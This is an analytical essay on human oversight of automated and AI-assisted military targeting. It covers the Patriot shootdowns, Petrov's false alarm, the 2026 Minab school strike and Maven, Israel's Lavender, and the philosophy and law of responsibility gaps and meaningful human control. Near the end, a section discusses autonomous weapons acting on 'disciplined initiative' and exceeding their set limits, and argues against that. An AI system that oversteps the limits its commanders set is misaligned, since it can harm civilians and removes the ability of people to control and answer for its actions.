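A panel of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. But the panel found that the batteries' largely automatic procedures, designed for heavy missile attacks, were poorly suited to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

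That ratio affects how far an operator should trust an alarm. Suppose a system recognised all nine missiles and mistook an aircraft for a missile in one of every 10,000 sorties, an error rate invented for illustration. It would raise about four false alarms, so roughly 31% of its alarms would be false (4.1 ÷ 13.1). With the same error rate and 900 incoming missiles, fewer than 1% would be false. Training that is reasonable for a mass attack can therefore be dangerous when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

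The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control, and better identification equipment and communications. Hawley agrees that the crews had too little real control. American policy required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, and he says officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

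But Hawley doubts that giving operators more to oversee is enough, because people are bad at watching for rare events. In 2004, a general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wants crews to train on difficult cases and stay in the job long enough to learn when to trust the machine. By 2017, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added false alarms like those of 2003 to its training, but had not made the training much longer. Operators were still making similar mistakes in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

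Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so he has a personal interest in seeing the shootdowns as proof he was right. But the British inquiry and the American panel support him on the training.

Moving authority further up the chain also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, prohibited them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile could strike before the Air Force gave permission. No more ballistic missiles threatened the batteries during that war, so the harm this delay might have caused is unknown.

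### An officer who dismissed the alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how the Soviet Union was already on alert for retaliation because its military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the warning centre. He had no authority to launch anything, but he was responsible for telling his superiors whether an attack had begun. He reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds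 as missile launches.

Petrov also said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. His decision was still defensible if reporting a false attack could do more harm than dismissing a real one. Officers above him might also have doubted the alarm, so no one can know whether he prevented a war, as admirers often say he did.

Yuri Votintsev, the general in charge of Soviet missile defence, later said that the service had noted Petrov's correct actions. According to Petrov, his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him for not keeping the duty log during the alarm. He received no reward, and believed that giving him one would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system. He moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, but denied that the army had forced him out. Much of this comes from interviews he gave in the 1990s and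 later, and no public record of the internal inquiry settles why his superiors reprimanded him.

### What accident files leave out

People remember these cases because they ended in deaths or nearly in a nuclear war. Investigators rarely examine decisions that end uneventfully, so accident files cannot show how often following or overriding a machine goes wrong. Suppose that 1,000 crews receive conflicting instructions, 900 follow the machine and 100 follow the controller, and one collision occurs in each group. Following the controller would be nine times as risky, at 1 in 100 compared with 1 in 900. But the two choices might look equally dangerous to investigators who had only the two accident reports and knew nothing about the other 998 crews.

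The same gap makes it hard to judge how seriously the Army should have taken Hawley's 1992 paper at the time. The paper looks prophetic because the Patriot later shot down friendly aircraft, but we would also need to know how many similar warnings about other systems came to nothing. Hawley himself says specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with automation but very weak at predicting when or how often.

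Knowing the outcome also makes the right choice look easier than it was. The Tupolev's instructor and Petrov both went against a machine, the instructor because he obeyed a person instead and Petrov because he trusted his own doubts. The instructor died and Petrov became famous, but if the American missiles had been real, Petrov's reasons for doubting them would read like excuses. The resting controller's absence seems reckless now, but it was normal practice among his colleagues on quiet nights.

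Even a thorough investigation cannot establish everything people were thinking. The Tupolev's recorders preserved the instructor's words but not his reasons. The BFU suggests that he may have trusted controllers highly, doubted that TCAS could overrule them, or not known that TCAS coordinated both aircraft, but it could not tell which. Early accounts can also be wrong. Soon after the collision, Swissinfo reported that, according to investigators, the controller had known in the final seconds that a crash was imminent. The final report found that he believed he had solved the problem and had returned his attention to the Airbus. In the Patriot cases, the Defense Science Board acknowledged that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes, and its full report is classified.

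None of these inquiries could test whether stricter accountability would have changed what people did, because there was no comparable crew that expected less scrutiny. The Tupolev's pilots, at least, already had a strong motive to choose correctly, since their own lives depended on it. They needed to know that the Boeing was also descending, and they needed a rule for which instruction to follow.

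## Who answered for AI-assisted strikes in Gaza and Iran?

The inquiries into the Überlingen collision and the Tornado shootdown published findings, so outsiders could learn who decided what and what each person knew. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military investigated the strike but had not released its findings by late November. Most of what outsiders know about the people who handled the target comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists. The Israeli officers who described how they approved machine-suggested targets in Gaza also spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes their account.

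### From a database entry to a missile

A fixed site such as a naval base usually becomes a potential target years before anyone attacks it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the United States selects these "deliberate" targets, and CSET's *Beyond Targeting* lists the planning stages for air operations. Together they give roughly this sequence:

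1. Intelligence analysts record what a site is and where it lies. In Minab's case the record belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service.
2. Staff at the regional headquarters, here US Central Command, develop the record into a possible target and add it to a list that military lawyers scrutinise.
3. Planners choose a weapon and assign an aircraft or ship to deliver it.
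4. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones.
5. A commander approves the strike and a crew launches the weapon.
6. Analysts assess the damage.

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), US forces in recent years had also used several intelligence sources for each target and had teams advise on nearby civilians. All these checks depend heavily on the first step. A lawyer who reads in a target file that a building belongs to a naval base can judge whether the base is a lawful target, but will not learn from the file that the building is a school.

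The Maven Smart System, integrated by the data company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for AI-assisted strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it as drawing on many data feeds, including a program that recognises targets automatically. Albergotti reports that users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, cutting hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and compare the fuel and munitions each option needs. It also takes in document summaries from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

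On this description, Maven saves time mainly in the second and third steps, which makes the remaining checks look slow to people in a hurry. Suppose planning a strike takes five hours and confirming that the site is still what the file describes takes one, a sixth of the total time. If software reduces planning to five minutes, that same hour is more than nine tenths of the total (60 ÷ 65) and becomes the obvious thing to cut.

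AI could have assisted the strike at Minab without picking the school as a target. Defense One (2026) relayed early reports that Claude had helped to plan the campaign, and many people suspected Claude. But Albergotti's sources say AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound at Minab had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades.

### How a school stayed on the list

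The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security dates its separation to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had blue and pink walls, a sports field painted on the asphalt and, for years, an online presence. The DIA's data still labelled the building as part of the base.

In a letter of 13 July published by the U.S. Senate (2026), lawmakers cited press reports that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the database that supplies targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database. The DIA was also late in replacing its old database, MIDB, with a new one called MARS. According to The Decoder, when Bloomberg asked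 about the flaws and the delay, the agency did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts.

Senior officers had a later chance to catch the error. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials received messages shortly before the war warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. The sources said that bypassing the warnings directly contributed to the strike on the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

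Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a school in Minab, Iran, during lessons, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Within two weeks, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said the inquiry had found the United States responsible.

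A fact-finding mission of independent experts, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base next door. This fits the database explanation, in which the missiles hit where they were aimed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Just Security's description contradicts him, and even an active base next door would not explain why anyone aimed at the school.

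Counts of the dead differ. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) gives the mission's figures. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives another count that includes the wounded. The newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives Bloomberg's figure.

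| Whose count | Deaths | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor (final count) | 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child | Crust News |
| UN fact-finding mission | More than 150, including about 120 children | Global Issues |
| Two legal scholars | At least 157, including 120 children; at least 95 wounded | Woodcock and Dorsey |
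| Bloomberg | At least 123 children | Erfan |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | At least 168 children and 14 teachers | Cohen and colleagues |
| Iranian state media, as AP reported it | 168 people, most of them children | AP |
| The Intercept | At least 175, most of them children | The Intercept |

The UN mission counted at least 178 people killed in two strikes that day, including 22 in the town of Lamerd. That leaves at least 156 killed in Minab, consistent with the prosecutor's count of 156. The prosecutor's list of pupils includes 73 boys, though many reports call the Minab school a girls' school.

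### A thousand targets and few people to check them

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but staff had longer to examine each target because most of the work came before the first launch. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's September investigation, the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars.

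The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says the department had hired about 166 of them under a 2022 policy. Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders cut such staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 department-wide. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

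Rechecking the list would have been a large job, but possible. If each of the 1,000 targets took an hour, an invented but plausible figure, 63 people could have finished in two eight-hour shifts each. Albergotti's sources say thousands of people gather intelligence and build target lists. Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist, working 48 hours without a break, would have had less than three minutes per target.

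Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. If so, these staff made an omission error. Skitka had warned her students that their aid could miss things, but Bloomberg's account does not establish what Maven's users had been told it would catch.

Erfan's newsletter openly opposes the administration, and its account of this expectation comes from unnamed officials cited by Bloomberg. Crust News and O'Connor repeat the finding that the military relied too much on AI, but they draw on earlier reporting and have not independently confirmed the finding.

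### Where each person could rely on someone else

The table follows the target from the analyst to the launch crew. The middle column describes the usual procedure for the lawyers, final reviewers and crew, and what journalists have reported for everyone else. The assumptions in the last column are inferred from each person's place in the chain, except for the expectation about Maven, which was reported.

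| Person | What they did | What they could assume |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Noted that the site looked like a school | Someone would transfer the note to the targeting database |
| Later reviewers of the site | Left the database unchanged | Earlier reviewers had settled what the site was |
| DIA staff | Supplied the old entry | Central Command would check its age before using it |
| Central Command's target staff | Made coordinates from the entry | The DIA had kept it current |
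| Military lawyers | Scrutinised the target list | The description of each site was accurate |
| Staff finalising targets | Used Maven to do hours of work in minutes | Maven would flag stale intelligence |
| Final reviewers | Looked for anomalies in the last two days | Others had already compared old and new images |
| Commanders | Put the targets on the strike list despite warnings | Lawyers and reviewers would stop a bad target |
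| Launch crew | Fired at the coordinates they received | Everyone before them had done their part |

Responsibility may diffuse more easily in a chain like this than between two operators side by side, because people in the chain rarely see whether the others have checked. The DIA and Central Command could each leave the same check to the other. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had the weakest excuse, because they were told in the messages that someone still needed to do the checking.

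Having many checkers helps only if they use different evidence. If five people each miss a wrong entry one time in five, and they check independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If the last four trust the first, the error gets through one time in five. At Minab, every person who signed off based on the DIA's description, without opening a recent image, added little protection against error.

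How far individual operators failed is much less certain. Preliminary findings, which several news organisations obtained from officials, support the account that the coordinates were made from outdated data. The accounts of the warnings and the trust in Maven come from fewer unnamed sources. Albergotti's sources described the final review as normal practice, but nobody has published evidence that it took place for the Minab site. It is also unknown how long anyone looked at the entry, or whether a recent image was available to them.

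Those gaps make it premature to call the strike a case of automation bias, since the definition Jovchevski and colleagues use excludes errors made when contrary evidence was unavailable or time was too short. That definition might not cover a planner with a few minutes per target. It also might not cover the commanders, who reportedly disregarded a warning rather than trusting a machine that gave none.

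### Do people, software or the Pentagon deserve the blame?

In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human error, telling Albergotti that analysts had missed changes in satellite images or had failed to put public information about the school into the database. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources, speaking about the Pentagon's inquiry, listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts.

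Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this feature as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. The feature shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had previously promised one. Whether Palantir shares the blame depends partly on what its contract and training materials had led users to expect, and neither side has published those documents.

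Crootof, a law professor writing in April, blames the Pentagon for a flawed targeting process and for abandoning its policy on civilian harm. She notes that US forces made similar mistakes before the current AI systems. In Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified people killed ten civilians. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. She argues that AI makes such errors faster and more numerous, and that putting a human in the loop does not solve the problem because people defer to machines.

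Most of these claims can be true together. A correct database entry would probably have saved the school. An officer who heeded the warnings, a properly staffed civilian-harm team or a Maven alert might also have saved it. Albergotti's sources best explain how the error began, since the label was already wrong before Maven was used in the campaign. Crootof better explains why nobody caught the error in 2026, because the Pentagon decided how many people would check, how quickly they would work and which software they would use.

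The most important disagreement for operators is whether Maven made people check targets less. Faster planning could have freed time for checking, or it could have produced more targets than anyone had time to check. An inquiry could test this by comparing how often staff opened recent images of old targets before and after they began using Maven, but nobody has published such a comparison.

The same argument has surrounded an older case, in which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet and the crew believed the label despite contrary data. O'Connor says investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Trusting a wrong label is also a human error, so the choice of words determines whether attention goes to the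 crew or to the system.

### Who has answered for Minab so far?

Central Command's assessment of a strike normally has three stages. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), staff finished the first two within a week and concluded that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually examine all the relevant images and intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

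A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry announced in March was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigators needed to have no connection to any agency involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA would have been reviewing a failure in its own database. But the inquiry's findings went to Central Command, which had carried out the strike. One of CNN's sources said both reviews could have happened at the same time.

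The findings reached Central Command in April. The US official said they were then delayed because they needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Crust News relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

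None of these reports mentions the military disciplining or charging anyone. Investigators did interview service members involved in the strike, so some people have had to explain themselves. The public has heard much less from the people above them. President Trump first said that Iran had carried out the strike, and by June was saying that "mistakes are made". AP reported in September that his administration had not directly accepted responsibility. By contrast, the head of the same command publicly accepted responsibility for what went wrong in the 2017 raid in Yemen.

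Secrecy also limits what other operators can learn. CNN's sources said Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although the lessons could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of over 340 a day. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision.

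### Human approval in Gaza

Israel reportedly used AI to identify possible targets in Gaza, as Crootof notes. The most detailed account of how people approved these targets came in April 2024 from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine*. They described a system called Lavender, which scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel, suggested buildings to attack.

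According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. The army then gave officers broad permission to act on Lavender's lists, around two weeks into the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly marked as a fighter.

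The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions. The two accounts could both be partly true, because officers might spend only 20 seconds on a target even if written rules require an independent examination.

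The Israeli military used software to help produce targets, and its stated rules required human analysts to verify them. Anonymous officers said the checks were brief, but it is an inference that longer checks would have led them to reject more targets. If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 names, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people wrongly. This is not a count of wrongful strikes, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The account does not name the officers or most of the people they targeted, so outsiders cannot match an approval to a particular death or find out whether anyone answered for it.

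Officers could assume that the sample had already shown Lavender to be reliable, while the staff who checked the sample could assume that an officer would still examine each name. Staff could estimate from a sample that one name in ten was wrong, but an officer could not use that estimate to tell whether a particular name was wrong.

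## Can someone always be held responsible, in ethics and in law?

Nine months after the strike on the school at Minab, nobody had publicly answered for it. The people who could demand an answer may not have done so, or the old database, the software and the many sign-offs may have left no single person who had done enough wrong to deserve the blame. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether machines can cause harms for which nobody deserves blame. Lawyers face a similar difficulty because most war crimes require intent.

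A wartime version of the rescue example helps with both problems. An operator supervises drones that search a town for enemy command posts. The drones recommend striking a building that gives off constant radio traffic, and the operator has thirty seconds to decide. The camera shows a flat roof, an aerial and two parked vans, none of which contradicts the recommendation, so the operator approves the strike. The building is a clinic, the vans are unmarked ambulances, and the radio traffic comes from their dispatcher. The strike kills twelve people. The operator believed in good faith that the target was military and ignored no evidence on the screen.

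### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. After an accident with an ordinary machine, he argued, people know where to look. The manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse, because the machine does what its maker designed it to do. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, and no programmer wrote the rules it ends up following. Set out in steps, the argument is:

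1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning machine can act in ways that nobody who built, deployed or operated it could control or foresee.
3. When such an act causes harm, none of those people is morally responsible for it.
4. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is.

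Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so societies would have to face the gap. Robert Sparrow went further in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that using autonomous weapons is wrong because an army can fight justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an AI system, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander who launched it did not choose the target, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine gains more freedom. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

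The clinic case is less extreme because a person approved the strike. But the operator could foresee little when approving it. Although they could have pressed cancel, they had no way to know about the dispatcher, and the commander and programmers knew even less about that building.

### Accepting the risk in advance

One reply is that whoever deploys an unpredictable machine accepts its risks. A drunk driver cannot foresee which pedestrian the car will hit, but is still to blame for hitting one. On this view, people can be responsible for a harm if they foresaw that kind of harm, even if they could not foresee the particular one.

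Commanders can foresee mistakes much better than individual operators can. Suppose each recommendation that operators approve has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An operator who approves one has little reason to expect a mistake. A commander who sets up a system for approving 200 should expect about four mistakes, and can be almost certain of at least one, because the chance of none is under 2% (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). The commander still cannot know which recommendations will be wrong. In a 2013 article, the political theorist Marcus Schulzke used a similar idea to spread moral responsibility along the chain of command, since commanders decide when and under what limits a machine may act.

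Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in 2015, proposing that a person of high standing could volunteer beforehand to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They argue that the volunteer doesn't need to control the weapon, because consent can replace control. This would guarantee that someone has to answer, much as Australian doctrine makes commanders accountable regardless of fault. It is less clear that it would make the volunteer guilty, since a parent can pay for a window that a child broke without being guilty of breaking it.

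This reply is hardest to defend when the commander took a reasonable risk. If experienced officers choose wrong targets 5% of the time and the drones only 2%, a commander who uses the drones reduces the expected number of mistakes, and may have done nothing wrong when one still happens. Defenders of the reply can accept this and call the deaths an accident, like a patient's death from a known risk of a well-performed operation. Sparrow's argument is stronger here than it first seems, because the drone selected the clinic as a target, whereas nobody selects a patient to die in surgery. Whether that difference matters depends on whether the families are owed a person to blame or only an honest explanation, compensation and a repair to the system.

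### Blaming the organisation

Another reply is that even if no programmer, commander or operator is to blame, the army might be. Devitt (2022) takes this position from the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from civilian deaths that result from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. Crawford argues that armed forces often present these deaths as accidents, or blame them on a few bad soldiers, when a change of policy could have prevented them.

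An organisation can also foresee things that no single member foresees. One unit may have reported that ambulance radios confuse the drones, while another wrote the operators' instructions without seeing the report. In that case, the organisation had all the information it needed to prevent the clinic strike, even though no individual did. At Minab, too, the analyst's note about the school never reached the targeting database.

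Critics object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame, so blaming it may not amount to moral blame. Devitt acknowledges the objection but treats organisational responsibility as a starting assumption. In practice, if the army as a whole accepts the blame, the officer who ignored the report about ambulance radios may also escape it. Blaming organisations therefore works best alongside asking what each person knew, and is most convincing when nobody knew enough.

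### A failure to enforce

The last reply is that people do have the necessary control and foresight, but institutions fail to hold them to account. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a series of human decisions always leads to the deployment of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They also doubt that the machines in Matthias's argument exist yet, and say it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. But activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

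Even if humans made every decision, it may be that none of them deserves blame. Nine people could each make a small, reasonable assumption, and those assumptions could together lead to the destruction of a clinic. According to Devitt, a person can be blamed only if their action caused the harm or contributed significantly to it, and was faulty, whether intentionally, recklessly (they foresaw the harm and did nothing) or negligently (they did not consider it). The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Ignorance is an excuse unless the person's own conduct kept them from learning more.

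The cases in Gaza and Iran fit the enforcement explanation better than the argument for a responsibility gap. A true gap requires a harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, even after proper testing, and neither case is a clear example. At Minab, an old label could cause a strike without any unexpected behavior by a learning machine. In Gaza, staff had reportedly measured Lavender's error rate before relying on it. If these accounts are right, people could have foreseen the mistakes.

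Devitt warns that operators may become moral crumple zones when enforcement fails, and calls them "cooked apples" rather than bad ones, meaning decent people whose organisation has put them in a position where they can hardly act well.

### What meaningful human control requires

If the trouble is that machines separate people from what happens, one answer is to demand that people keep enough control to answer for it. Campaigners and diplomats call this meaningful human control. Definitions vary, and Hepworth and colleagues list four features that recur in them:

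- Operators have the training and information to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene, with enough time to understand what they see.
- The machine behaves predictably and reliably.
- A system of accountability covers it from design to retirement.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to people and machines working together and proposed two conditions.

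The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the machine, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The commander's reason for striking the building was that enemy officers were inside. The drones responded to radio traffic, which usually accompanies a command post but also an ambulance dispatcher. They would have recommended the clinic whether or not any soldiers were there, so they failed to track the reason that would have justified the strike.

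The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them morally responsible for its effects. In the clinic case, an engineer might know that ambulance radios confuse the drones but never expect to answer for a strike, while the commander expects to answer for one but has never heard of the problem. The strike then can't be traced to anyone in the required way, even though many people were involved.

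On this account, a person can be at the controls without having control. An operator who approves every recommendation may satisfy neither condition, and a machine working alone under well-chosen limits could satisfy both. This helps explain why Patriot crews could have "positive human control" on paper but so little of it in practice.

The tracking and tracing conditions are hard to apply. Every machine relies on imperfect signs of what people care about, so someone must decide how often tracking may fail. The relevant people may also have different reasons. A commander may want an enemy headquarters destroyed quickly, while a military lawyer wants proof that it is a headquarters, and a system that responds well to one may serve the other badly. An advantage of tracing is that an organisation can check it before deployment, by asking whether anyone understands the machine's weaknesses and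 expects to be held responsible for them.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command, which extends mission command to machines, for two main military reasons. First, an enemy will try to cut radio links, so a machine that needs constant supervision may become useless when it is needed most. Second, faster decisions are one of the main advantages of an autonomous machine, and waiting for a person removes that advantage.

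The term comes from Devitt, who used it for a somewhat different idea. As Hepworth and colleagues explain, Devitt suggested "advanced control directives", modelled on the instructions patients write in case they become unable to decide about their treatment. A commander would specify beforehand what the machine may do in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues rely instead on the general principles of mission command.

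Hepworth and colleagues define control narrowly, as direct human oversight with the ability to intervene, and their criticism applies mainly to that kind. A broken radio link does rule it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version does not require a live link, and tracking a commander's reasons is close to following a commander's intent. Limits on where, when and against what a machine may act would count as control in their terms and as command in Hepworth and colleagues' terms, so the dispute on these points is mostly about words.

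The main difference between strict control and mission command is what the machine should do when the link fails and it reaches a limit. Under strict control, it would stop or wait. Mission command calls for disciplined initiative, like that of the uncrewed vehicle that took a longer detour than its orders allowed. The detour saved a soldier, but a weapon that exceeded its limits in the same way might attack a building that the commander had never considered. Commanders sometimes have to set limits in advance because radios can be jammed, but that doesn't show that the machine should be free to exceed them.

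A second objection concerns what a machine can contribute to a command relationship. Hepworth and colleagues rule out mutual trust for machines and give a mixed "yes and no" to shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. They consider risk acceptance well suited to machines, which can calculate risks. But accepting a risk takes more than calculating it, because a commander who accepts a risk also agrees to answer for it. A human subordinate who misreads the commander's intent can be called to explain and may share the blame. If a machine misreads it, that share of the blame falls on someone else or on nobody, which is the problem Matthias described.

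### Can a commander be guilty of what a machine did?

Criminal law already has a rule for leaders who did not pull the trigger. Command responsibility makes a superior guilty of crimes that subordinates committed and the superior failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires a prosecutor to prove several things about a military commander:

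- Forces under the commander's effective command or authority, and control, committed a crime that the court can try.
- They did so as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or stop it, or to report it for investigation.

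This rule fits drones badly. "Forces" has always meant people, and lawyers normally treat a drone as a weapon that forces use. Even if a court counted a drone as part of a commander's forces, the drone could not commit the underlying crime, because the court can try only human beings and the crimes in the statute generally require intent and knowledge. If the drones misidentify the clinic and the operator honestly believes the identification, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the commander could share the guilt.

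The knowledge requirement is another obstacle to applying command responsibility. A commander who knows that 2% of recommendations are wrong knows that mistakes will happen, but a mistake is not usually a crime. The rule would apply as it always has if operators were approving strikes on buildings they knew to be clinics and the commander should have noticed this from the reports. The guilty subordinates would be human, and the drones would be their weapons.

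Courts also judge a commander's response by what the commander could have done. In 2018, the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, by three votes to two, of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties of commanding troops from far away. A commander whose software approves targets faster than anyone can review them might make a similar argument, though a prosecutor could reply that the commander chose to let the software work that fast.

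Devitt reports Miller's 2020 proposal to use this body of law to define meaningful human control. Commanders have a duty to take reasonable measures against violations by their forces, so the term should mean whatever control they need to fulfil that duty. They would have to understand a weapon's purpose, abilities and limits, restrict where and for how long it operates, and add supervision where many civilians are present. This gives a vague term a practical test. It also means a commander can fail in this duty without being guilty under Article 28, because the duty applies before anyone commits a crime.

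### Why an honest mistake is often no war crime

A prosecutor could instead charge the operator or the commander directly. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian buildings, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime. For example, someone who honestly mistakes a clinic for a headquarters does not intend to attack a clinic. The mistake need not be reasonable, although a court may not believe that a very unreasonable mistake was honest.

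Carelessness is therefore usually not enough to convict. Judges disagree more about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that reckless attacks on civilians could count as wilful. The International Criminal Court has read its statute more strictly. A commander who knew that the drones often mistook clinics for headquarters and kept using them might be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Court's.

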